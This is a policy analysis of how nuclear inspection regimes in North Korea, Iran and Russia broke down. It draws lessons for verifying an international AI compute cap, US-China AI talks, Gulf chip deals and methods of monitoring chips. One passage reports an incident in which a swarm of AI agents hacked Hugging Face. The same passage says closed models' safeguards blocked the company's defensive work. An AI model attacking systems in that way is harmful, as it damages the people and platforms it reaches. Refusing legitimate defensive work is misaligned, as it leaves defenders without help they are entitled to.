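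Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in return for a US promise of fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. About 8,000 used fuel rods, from which a reprocessing plant can extract plutonium, stayed in a pond beside the reactor.

The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. They said North Korean diplomats had admitted it, but North Korea denied this. In November the United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, so each side could say the other had broken the deal first. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a working enrichment plant. This suggests the accusation was broadly right, but it doesn't show how far the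 work had got by 2002.

On 12 December 2002 North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart its frozen facilities (IAEA 2002). It also asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and threatened to remove them itself if the agency was slow, according to an IAEA report to its board. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts.

North Korea began cutting the seals on 21 December, first at the reactor and then at the pond holding the fuel rods. By 24 December it had also disabled the monitoring at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants. On 27 December it ordered the inspectors out, and they left on the 31st, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. Yousry Abushady, who ran the agency's work in the country, recalled that inspectors watched the North Koreans switch off the cameras and remove the seals. Foreign governments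 therefore knew almost to the hour when the freeze ended, but they had only nine days between the first letter and the first cut seal.

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, though the answer made little practical difference by January 2003.

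North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 spent fuel rods by the end of June 2003, six months after the inspectors left. American visitors found the storage pond empty in January 2004. The rods probably held around 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several bombs. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

In arms control, *breakout time* is how long a state needs, once it stops complying, to obtain what an agreement was meant to deny it. North Korea's was short because the freeze had left the rods and the reprocessing plant intact on the same site. An AI treaty that only required companies to switch off their largest clusters would also leave a government with a short breakout time.

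Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and tested a second bomb the next month. The IAEA now monitors the country from outside. According to UN News (2025), its head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2025 that the Yongbyon reactor was probably running and that reprocessing had probably resumed. He also described a new building that resembled a known enrichment site. Satellite images can show that a plant is operating or under construction, but they can't measure how much plutonium it produces.

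### The American exit from the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Many power stations use uranium enriched to up to 5%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. Iran also let the IAEA put cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

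President Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving it and would restore sanctions. He objected that some of the limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, but did not say that Iran had violated the terms, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). The next day Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, confirmed that Iran was keeping its commitments.

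In this case, the democracy abandoned the agreement while the authoritarian government was complying with it. The exit came after an opponent of the deal won an election, which is the main way one would expect a democracy's promises to fail. There was some warning, because Trump had been publicly threatening to leave since January.

Iran waited exactly a year, then began dropping its commitments step by step on 8 May 2019, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA had reported in 2022 that Iran enriched uranium to 5% from July 2019, to 20% from January 2021 and to 60% from April 2021. Enrichment to 60% began six days after an explosion at Iran's main enrichment plant, which Iran blamed on Israel.

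Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, fell sharply because enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%. The deal's designers had aimed to keep it at about a year, but in February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put it at about twelve days. Turning that uranium into a working weapon would have taken longer.

For the first 21 months of this escalation, the inspectors kept all the access the deal gave them. Other governments knew how much uranium Iran had and how far it was enriched, even though they could not persuade Iran to stop.

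### How Iran cut back the inspections

Iran's parliament passed a law in December 2020 requiring the government to reduce inspections unless sanctions were lifted. President Hassan Rouhani opposed it. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could have blocked it but did not, so the parliament was hardly a check on the top leadership. However, the law gave almost twelve weeks' warning of the change. The IAEA (2021) reported that Iran's formal letter, on 15 February 2021, gave eight days' warning and listed eight sets of measures that Iran would end.

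| Date | What inspectors lost | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Short-notice access, daily visits to enrichment plants, checks on centrifuge workshops and uranium ore | Regular visits to enrichment plants; cameras that kept recording |
| June 2022 | 27 cameras and two measuring devices | Regular visits to enrichment plants; about 40 other cameras |
| June 2025 | All visits, once Israel began bombing | Satellite images |
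| Later in 2025 | Enrichment plants and other bombed sites | Visits to some undamaged sites |
| Since February 2026 | Nearly all the undamaged sites too | Visits to one nuclear power station; satellite images |

After the first cut in monitoring, the remaining cameras kept recording under a compromise that the agency and Iran announced on 21 February 2021. Iran would keep the recordings under seal and hand them over only if it returned to the deal. The compromise lasted until 8 June 2022, when the IAEA's board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material. Iran told the agency to remove the equipment, and inspectors began the next day. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that this did not affect about 40 other cameras, which Iran had to accept under its basic agreement with the agency.

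On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of that basic agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency it was setting up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on the 13th, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on the 22nd. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

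Iran has kept most inspectors from returning to work, though it did not expel them in 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes an agreement on new procedures that Iran and the agency signed in Cairo on 9 September 2025. Iran took no steps to carry it out, and declared it over on 20 November, when the IAEA's board demanded details of Iran's uranium stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the power station at Bushehr in the autumn quarter of 2026.

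The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its basic agreement under any circumstances. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the state broadcaster PressTV. The bombing explains why inspections stopped in June 2025, but it is a weaker excuse for refusing access to sites that were not bombed. Still, a government that expects another attack has a reason not to reveal where its uranium is, and the IAEA cannot protect the sites its inspectors have visited.

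When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That would be enough for about ten bombs, by the agency's rule of thumb, if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors normally check such material about once a month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. The agency also did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

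Satellite images have helped only a little. In early 2026 they showed vehicles coming and going at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. They also showed activity at two bombed enrichment sites, but the IAEA said it could not confirm the purpose without access, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

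### Why a gap in the records can't be repaired

Inspectors count Iran's centrifuges, and cameras in the centrifuge workshops show whether anyone has made or moved any since the last count. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it is interrupted, inspectors can count everything again when they return, but they will only count what the government shows them.

Suppose inspectors count 1,000 centrifuges in a country whose workshops can make ten a day. The cameras then stop recording for 150 days, long enough for the workshops to make up to 1,500 more. When the inspectors return, the government declares that it made 800, produces matching paperwork and shows them 1,800 machines. The figures agree, but the country could still have up to 700 more in a warehouse. Recounting the 1,800 machines won't show whether it does, and each further day without cameras adds ten to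 the number that could be hidden.

In June 2022 the IAEA estimated that it might still be able to restore its monitoring record in Iran if it could reinstall the cameras within three to four weeks, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Five months later it said that a later repair would require Iran to hand over the sealed recordings so that inspectors could check that they were complete and untouched. Inspectors would then compare the recordings with Iran's declarations, and Iran's production records with other evidence. Even then, the agency could not rule out that Iran had been far more active during the months without cameras. By 2025 it had concluded that it would never recover the lost record of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore.

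The sealed recordings also had a gap. In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some cameras and destroyed data, and Iran did not allow replacements until December. The agency could not be sure whether anyone had made centrifuge parts there in the meantime.

This problem would be worse under an AI treaty. Inspectors who returned to a data centre could count the chips again, but probably could not find out what the chips had computed. In four weeks, a gap the IAEA thought it might tolerate in Iran, a thousand H100 chips could almost reach the draft treaty's limit.

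### Russia's suspension of New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers ready for use, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 on-site inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications (almost six a day) and 42 sets of data on their forces, and held 19 meetings of the commission that handled disputes.

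All inspections under the New START treaty took place in its first nine years. The United States and Russia agreed to pause them in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and both expected to resume. In August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States tried to restart inspections, but Russia refused. Its foreign ministry complained that the American conditions created "unilateral advantages for the United States", according to the Arms Control Association. In November, Russia also called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. The State Department said on 31 January 2023 that it could not certify Russia's compliance.

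On 21 February Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Both houses of the Russian parliament approved the suspension the next day, and Putin signed it into law on 28 February.

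New START allowed a party to withdraw with three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, as the Arms Control Association's *Putin’s Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START* pointed out. By suspending the treaty, Russia got out of the duties it disliked without giving notice. It stopped exchanging data and sending the treaty's notifications. It said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and it continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In June 2023 the United States stopped most of its own notifications in response, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

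Russia's promise to respect the limits was harder to check for warheads than for the missiles and bombers that carry them. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each country could probably keep track of the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence. But one missile can carry several warheads under its nose cone, and satellites can't see how many. Inspectors used to check this at missile bases, so confidence about warhead numbers would decline the longer they stayed away.

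The available evidence suggests that Russia stayed at or close to the warhead limit at first. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the State Department thought that Russia was probably under the limit of 1,550 at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. Russia had an interest in restraint, because a build-up would have given the United States a reason to load some of its many stored warheads onto its missiles.

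### After New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Russian state media outlet Vesti (2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Washington had some reason to hesitate, because the offer would have left warheads uninspected, but it refused limits that Russia said it was willing to keep.

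*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. In August Kommersant found that no dialogue was under way. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it set no new limits.

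### Speed and partial compliance

| | North Korea | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | Disputed | The United States, in May 2018 | Russia, in August 2022, after an agreed pause |
| Formal warning | 9 days before cutting seals; 1 day before leaving the NPT | 8 days in 2021; 1 day in 2022 | None |
| Earlier signs of trouble | About 2 months | Almost 12 weeks before the 2021 cuts | About 6 months |
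| Monitoring lost | All of it, within 19 days | Part in 2021 and 2022; nearly all since June 2025 | Inspections, data exchanges and most notifications |
| What outsiders could still see | Plants operating, new buildings | Enrichment plants until June 2025; since then mostly satellite images | Missiles, launchers and bombers, but not warheads |
| What the state gained, and when | Plutonium for several bombs in 6 months; a test in 45 | 60% uranium 53 days after the first cuts, though inspectors could still measure it | Secrecy about warheads at once; no known large build-up before the treaty expired |

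The formal warnings were all far too short to help a country that needed months to restart an AI programme. But each government had been quarrelling publicly with its partners for at least two months before it acted. The parties to an AI treaty would therefore have more time if they began preparing at the first refusal or threat instead of waiting for a formal letter. This would produce some false alarms, since governments make many threats they never carry out.

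Only North Korea abandoned both the limits and the inspections at once. Iran and Russia each kept part of their agreement. From 2019 until early 2021, Iran openly exceeded the limits but let inspectors measure by how much. Russia shut out the inspectors and promised to respect the limits. Iran's approach gave the other parties better information for judging how urgent the danger was, although it looked worse at the time because it plainly broke the deal's central terms. If a government were going to weaken an AI treaty, its partners might prefer that it exceed the compute cap under inspection rather than expel the inspectors and promise that it was still complying.

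Partial compliance also makes it harder to decide when to respond. Each of Iran's steps in 2021 and 2022 was small enough for the IAEA to seek a compromise that saved some of its access. This was sensible because the remaining visits were valuable, but it left no obvious moment to declare the arrangement over, and by June 2025 the agency had already permanently lost its record of Iran's centrifuges. Russia's case shows that a pause both sides accept for good reasons can also become permanent once they quarrel about something else.

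Once inspectors leave, they may also be kept out for a long time. North Korea readmitted them after about four and a half years, and let them stay for only two years. American inspectors had not returned to Russia's missile bases when the treaty expired. The IAEA was still trying to get back into Iran's enrichment plants in November 2026.

These three cases show how inspections tend to end, but not how often they end. The IAEA still inspects many other authoritarian states without a crisis. Iran's and Russia's records also don't fit a simple contrast between reliable democracies and unreliable dictatorships.

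## What China, the Gulf states and the United States have promised on AI

North Korea, Iran and Russia accepted inspectors and later shut them out. No government has yet agreed to let foreigners inspect its AI training, and most of the promises that governments and companies have made on AI are much weaker than an agreement to accept inspectors. They can be *statements*, which declare a view or an aim; *voluntary pledges*, which name something the maker will do but carry no penalty for failing; or *binding duties*, which are backed by a contract or a law.

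| Date | Promise | Made by | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | To study the risks of frontier AI together (Bletchley Declaration) | 28 countries and the EU | Statement |
| April 2024 | To protect American AI technology in the UAE | Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 | Binding duty |
| May 2024 | To set limits on the risk from frontier models (Seoul commitments) | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | Voluntary pledge |
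| November 2024 | To keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi | Statement |
| December 2024 | To test models and set up safety teams | 17 Chinese companies | Voluntary pledge |
| November 2025 | To meet security and reporting conditions for American chips | G42 and the Saudi company Humain | Binding duty |
| September 2026 | To hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for incidents | The United States and China | Voluntary pledge |
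| November 2026 | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Trump and Xi, according to an American official | Statement, spoken only |

The binding duties all concern American technology in the Gulf, and their main purpose is to keep China from obtaining it. No commitment in the table limits the size of the models anyone may train.

### Statements and company pledges

China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It acknowledges that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. A government could hardly break it, because it doesn't define which models are too dangerous to build or require anyone to share particular information. China did not sign the later ministers' statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025, which China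 did sign.

The statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima on 16 November 2024 is narrower and clearer. Both governments wrote in their accounts of the meeting that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a change for China, because six months earlier an American official had publicly urged Beijing to say it. But the promise is probably easy for both sides to keep, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. Neither country can check the other's command systems.

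The Seoul summit also produced the most demanding company pledge. Signatories promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The first signatories included G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu. In December 2025 the evaluator METR counted twelve companies worldwide that had published safety policies of this kind, including G42 but no Chinese companies.

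Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, try to make their models misbehave before releasing them, protect their data, and study the risks of frontier systems. They did not promise to stop at any level of risk. The pledge was organised by an industry alliance with close ties to China's industry ministry, so companies probably have more reason to take it seriously than they would a purely private one, but may lose interest if the ministry does.

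China's AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, debuted in Paris in February 2025. It brings together existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. It has no known power to block a model's release. Its members could still help shape an agreement and defend it at home, as China's arms control experts did with the nuclear test ban.

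### China's proposals for the rest of the world

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China proposed a new international organisation for AI in July 2025. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China promotes the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate.

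This emphasis on sharing would be hard to reconcile with a compute cap. In September 2026 Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". It probably meant American chip controls, but a Chinese leader who wanted to leave a cap could use the same words. But China also cares what these countries think of it. Appeals from countries without nuclear weapons helped persuade it to stop nuclear testing, and similar appeals might influence it again if developing countries came to want limits on AI.

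### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Under Biden, American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Contacts resumed in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times.

| When and where | In an official written account | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | No formal AI dialogue | The two sides discussed having one |
| 20 September, New York | Nothing | The US Treasury secretary says the dialogue exists, and has proposed warnings about AI incidents |
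| 24–26 September, Washington | A dialogue, with another round due by November; an agreement to set up an incident channel | Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", and says China does too |
| 19–20 November, Shenzhen and after | In China's account, Xi calls for both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control | The Treasury secretary says the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

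Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two countries discussed an AI dialogue at their May summit but did not formalise it. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The American think tank CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), thought Beijing was mainly trying to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Both may be right, but if China talks about AI partly to avoid export controls, it will have less reason to keep talking once the United States imposes them anyway.

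In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue. Trump meanwhile told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. The next day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

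The Chinese announcement was almost identical. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The next exchange is to take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, though many researchers use the term only for systems far more capable than people. The wording is harmless in an announcement of talks, but a treaty that used "super intelligence" in one version and "AI" in the other would invite arguments about what it covered.

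The governments agreed to set up the incident channel, but the agreement did not itself open it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help. Classification matters for incidents like the one in July, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent had proposed warnings about incidents that could threaten national security, and Washington could easily have decided that an attack on a private company didn't qualify.

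Even a well-designed communication channel fails if nobody answers. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. China has also closed channels deliberately, including military and climate talks in 2022.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's appeal on AI safety and an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, which sounds more like commerce than safety. Neither report mentions the dialogue or the incident channel. The two leaders also issued a statement with Vladimir Putin that day on nuclear risks and other matters, but the full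 text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

The strongest claims came from American officials speaking afterwards. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work. "Involved" could describe a human who approves a list of targets in ten seconds or one who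 studies each target for an hour. Beijing could also later deny having agreed to Bessent's version, and there is no shared text to settle the matter.

### Chips and assurances in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have made more concrete promises because they want something the United States can withhold. G42 once used a lot of Chinese equipment. In December 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that it would phase this out because it could not work with both China and the United States. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April, and the two signed what Microsoft called a binding agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to the US and UAE governments.

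During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting American technology. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the country could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating there would get the rest. The first large approval for G42 came in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of G42's reported yearly share. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish.

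These assurances rest on company contracts, export licences and understandings between governments, and no ratified treaty backs them. They mainly cover who gets the chips, so G42 could probably train a dangerous model on its approved chips without breaking its promise to keep them from China.

The Gulf rulers answer to no independent court, so the incentive to comply has to come from the chip export licences. Because the chips arrive in batches, a company that cheats keeps the ones it has but may lose the next generation, along with technical support. American companies also run many of the data centres, so their staff might notice if chips went missing.

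Suppose that American chips are worth $2 billion a year to a Gulf company, and that it could earn $3 billion once by secretly letting a banned customer use them. It has a 50% chance of being caught, which would cost it five years of supplies. The expected loss is:

*L* = *p* × *n* × *v* × (1 − *s*)

Here *p* is the chance of being caught, *n* the number of years without supplies, *v* the yearly value of those supplies, and *s* the share of that value the company could replace from other suppliers. If it could replace nothing, the expected loss is 0.5 × 5 × 2, or $5 billion, so cheating is unprofitable. If it could replace more than 40%, the expected loss falls below $3 billion and cheating becomes profitable. The numbers are invented, but they show that a supplier can lose its leverage long before the buyer becomes self-sufficient.

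The threat also has to be believable. American companies are investing heavily in the Gulf and would lobby against a cut-off, so Washington might overlook a small violation. And if Washington stopped supplies over an unrelated quarrel, the company would lose its reason to comply, even if it had kept every promise.

### How long China will need foreign chips

Many people who hope to hold China to an AI agreement rely on similar leverage. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, and Roytburg reports that loosening the export controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. China might therefore accept limits on training in return for a steady supply of chips, and keep to those limits to avoid losing it. But *s* is likely to rise. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. A promise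 that depended on imported chips would then weaken each year, even if the leader, the treaty and the inspectors stayed the same.

This could take longer than either government expects. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and about 2% in 2027. If that is roughly right, China is improving its chips while falling further behind in total supply. Chinese companies also use foreign chips by renting capacity in data centres abroad. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

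Dependence on American chips encourages a country to keep its AI commitments only if it receives chips for complying and loses them for cheating. American export controls apply to China regardless of how carefully its companies handle AI safety. The United States allows some sales of advanced technology to China, Legis1 notes, but it has not tied them to limits on AI training. To gain leverage, it would have to sell more chips, which would help China train larger models and stockpile chips in case the agreement failed.

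Self-sufficiency in chips might also have the opposite effect, making China more willing to restrain its technology companies at home, if the Carnegie Endowment is right that Beijing tightens control of them when it feels strong. But that wouldn't necessarily make China more willing to accept foreign limits.

### Fear of accidents

Another argument for expecting China to comply, independent of chips, is that its leaders could lose as much as American ones if an AI system escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon. Sun calls this an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, and argues that an incident channel can work without strategic trust. The hack of Hugging Face shows how easily such incidents cross borders. The company's chief executive told the Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked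 the work, so it used an open Chinese one.

Fear works best as a reason to comply when each government benefits from its own compliance. If China tells the United States that a Chinese model is attacking banks, it may get help and avoid American retaliation, so it would want to do this even without a treaty. At the same Security Council meeting, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with agreements of this kind, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then developing ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

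A compute cap would require much more. Each government would have to believe that a large training run is dangerous even when its own companies do it, and that the danger is worse than letting the other country lead. Otherwise, both could sincerely fear accidents and still race. Even Amodei, while calling for a slowdown, wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up.

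Foreigners also can't see how afraid the leaders are. Xi's phrase about human control is easy to repeat. Beijing would be more convincing if it delayed a commercially important model for safety reasons, or began to enforce rules against severe risks, which its yearly campaigns against AI misuse have not targeted. A serious accident could change this quickly in either country. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union helped to negotiate a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within about five months. The convention required governments to share warnings, but not to close any reactors.

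### American reversals

The United States has been an unsteady partner on AI by the same standard. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the draft treaty's limit, and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and other American policies have lasted less time.

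| American policy | Started | Changed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest training runs | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Just under 15 months |
| Worldwide limits on AI chip exports | January 2025 | Dropped in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply | 4 months |
| Ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | Reversed in July 2025 | 3 months |
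| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Lifted in July 2026 | 19 days |

The first two changes followed an election. The Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, so that change came with plenty of warning. The other two happened under a sitting president. No veto player could block them, because all four policies rested on powers that the executive can use alone.

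US policy on the release of AI models became confusing in 2026. In June Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI later limited a release at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a de facto licensing system. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A Chinese official trying to learn what Washington requires of its own companies would therefore face some of the same difficulty that Americans face with Beijing.

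None of these reversals broke a promise to China, and some may have been sensible corrections. Stricter government control of powerful models could make an international agreement easier to enforce. But a partner still has to plan for how often policy changes, even when the changes are improvements.

Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* argues that Chinese leaders' caution may come partly from an assumption that America will compete with China however friendly Trump sounds. Recent events support that assumption. In September, about two weeks before Trump welcomed Xi to Washington, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls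 remained. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Beijing could reasonably expect Washington to keep attending talks, which take little effort and suit both presidents. If an American limit on AI training rested on an executive order, Beijing could not safely assume that it would outlast the president who accepted it, or even that the same president would keep it. A limit in an act of Congress would be safer, since repealing it would normally take votes in both houses and a public debate that Chinese diplomats could follow. Beijing would also be more likely to learn of a secret American violation than Washington would be to learn of a Chinese one, because American employees, journalists and legislators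 can speak more freely. But Beijing should not expect good behaviour on AI to win relief from export controls unless an agreement says so.

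## Which ways of checking an AI agreement survive a loss of cooperation

The United States and China have both changed their AI rules within months, so each would want ways of checking an agreement that still worked after the other stopped cooperating. Few exist. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates twenty ways of using hardware to monitor or limit AI and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Satellites and customs records are available now but reveal little about what chips are computing. Inspectors are also available, but a government can expel them.

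### What the parties would check

Governments that limited AI development would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. (MIRI is the American research institute where they did the work.)

These checks depend on one another. A count of the computing done at declared sites means little if thousands of chips are somewhere else, and a reassuring test of a model means little if the government has a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which could be small and scattered.

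How well a check would survive a change of policy depends largely on how often the inspected government has to consent to it. Some methods need no consent, some need it only when engineers install the equipment, and some need it every day.

### Methods that need no consent

**Satellites and heat images.** Satellites can usually recognise a site with 10,000 H100 chips by its cooling equipment. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, but its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building stand out. Drones would take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them.

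In the first week after a government reversed its commitments, satellites might show trucks removing equipment, but they would not show whether a busy data centre had switched from serving customers to training a forbidden model. They would be more useful if the treaty had shut some large sites completely, because any new heat there would be suspicious, just as new CFC-11 emissions were after legal production ended. Satellite monitoring is ready now, but it often misses smaller sites.

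**Electricity use.** Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices. Foreign satellites can spot the transmission lines to a large site, but the local utility holds the records of how much power the site uses. Scher and colleagues think governments would share these records more readily than most intelligence, but after a reversal, the government could stop sending them.

Even complete records would leave many sites that could be training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors relying on power readings would mistake other work for AI training.

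**Chip sales and customs records.** Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. None of these companies is Chinese, so Beijing could not destroy their sales records. In the first week after a reversal, other governments could use the records to estimate how many foreign-made chips China might gather, and stop further deliveries.

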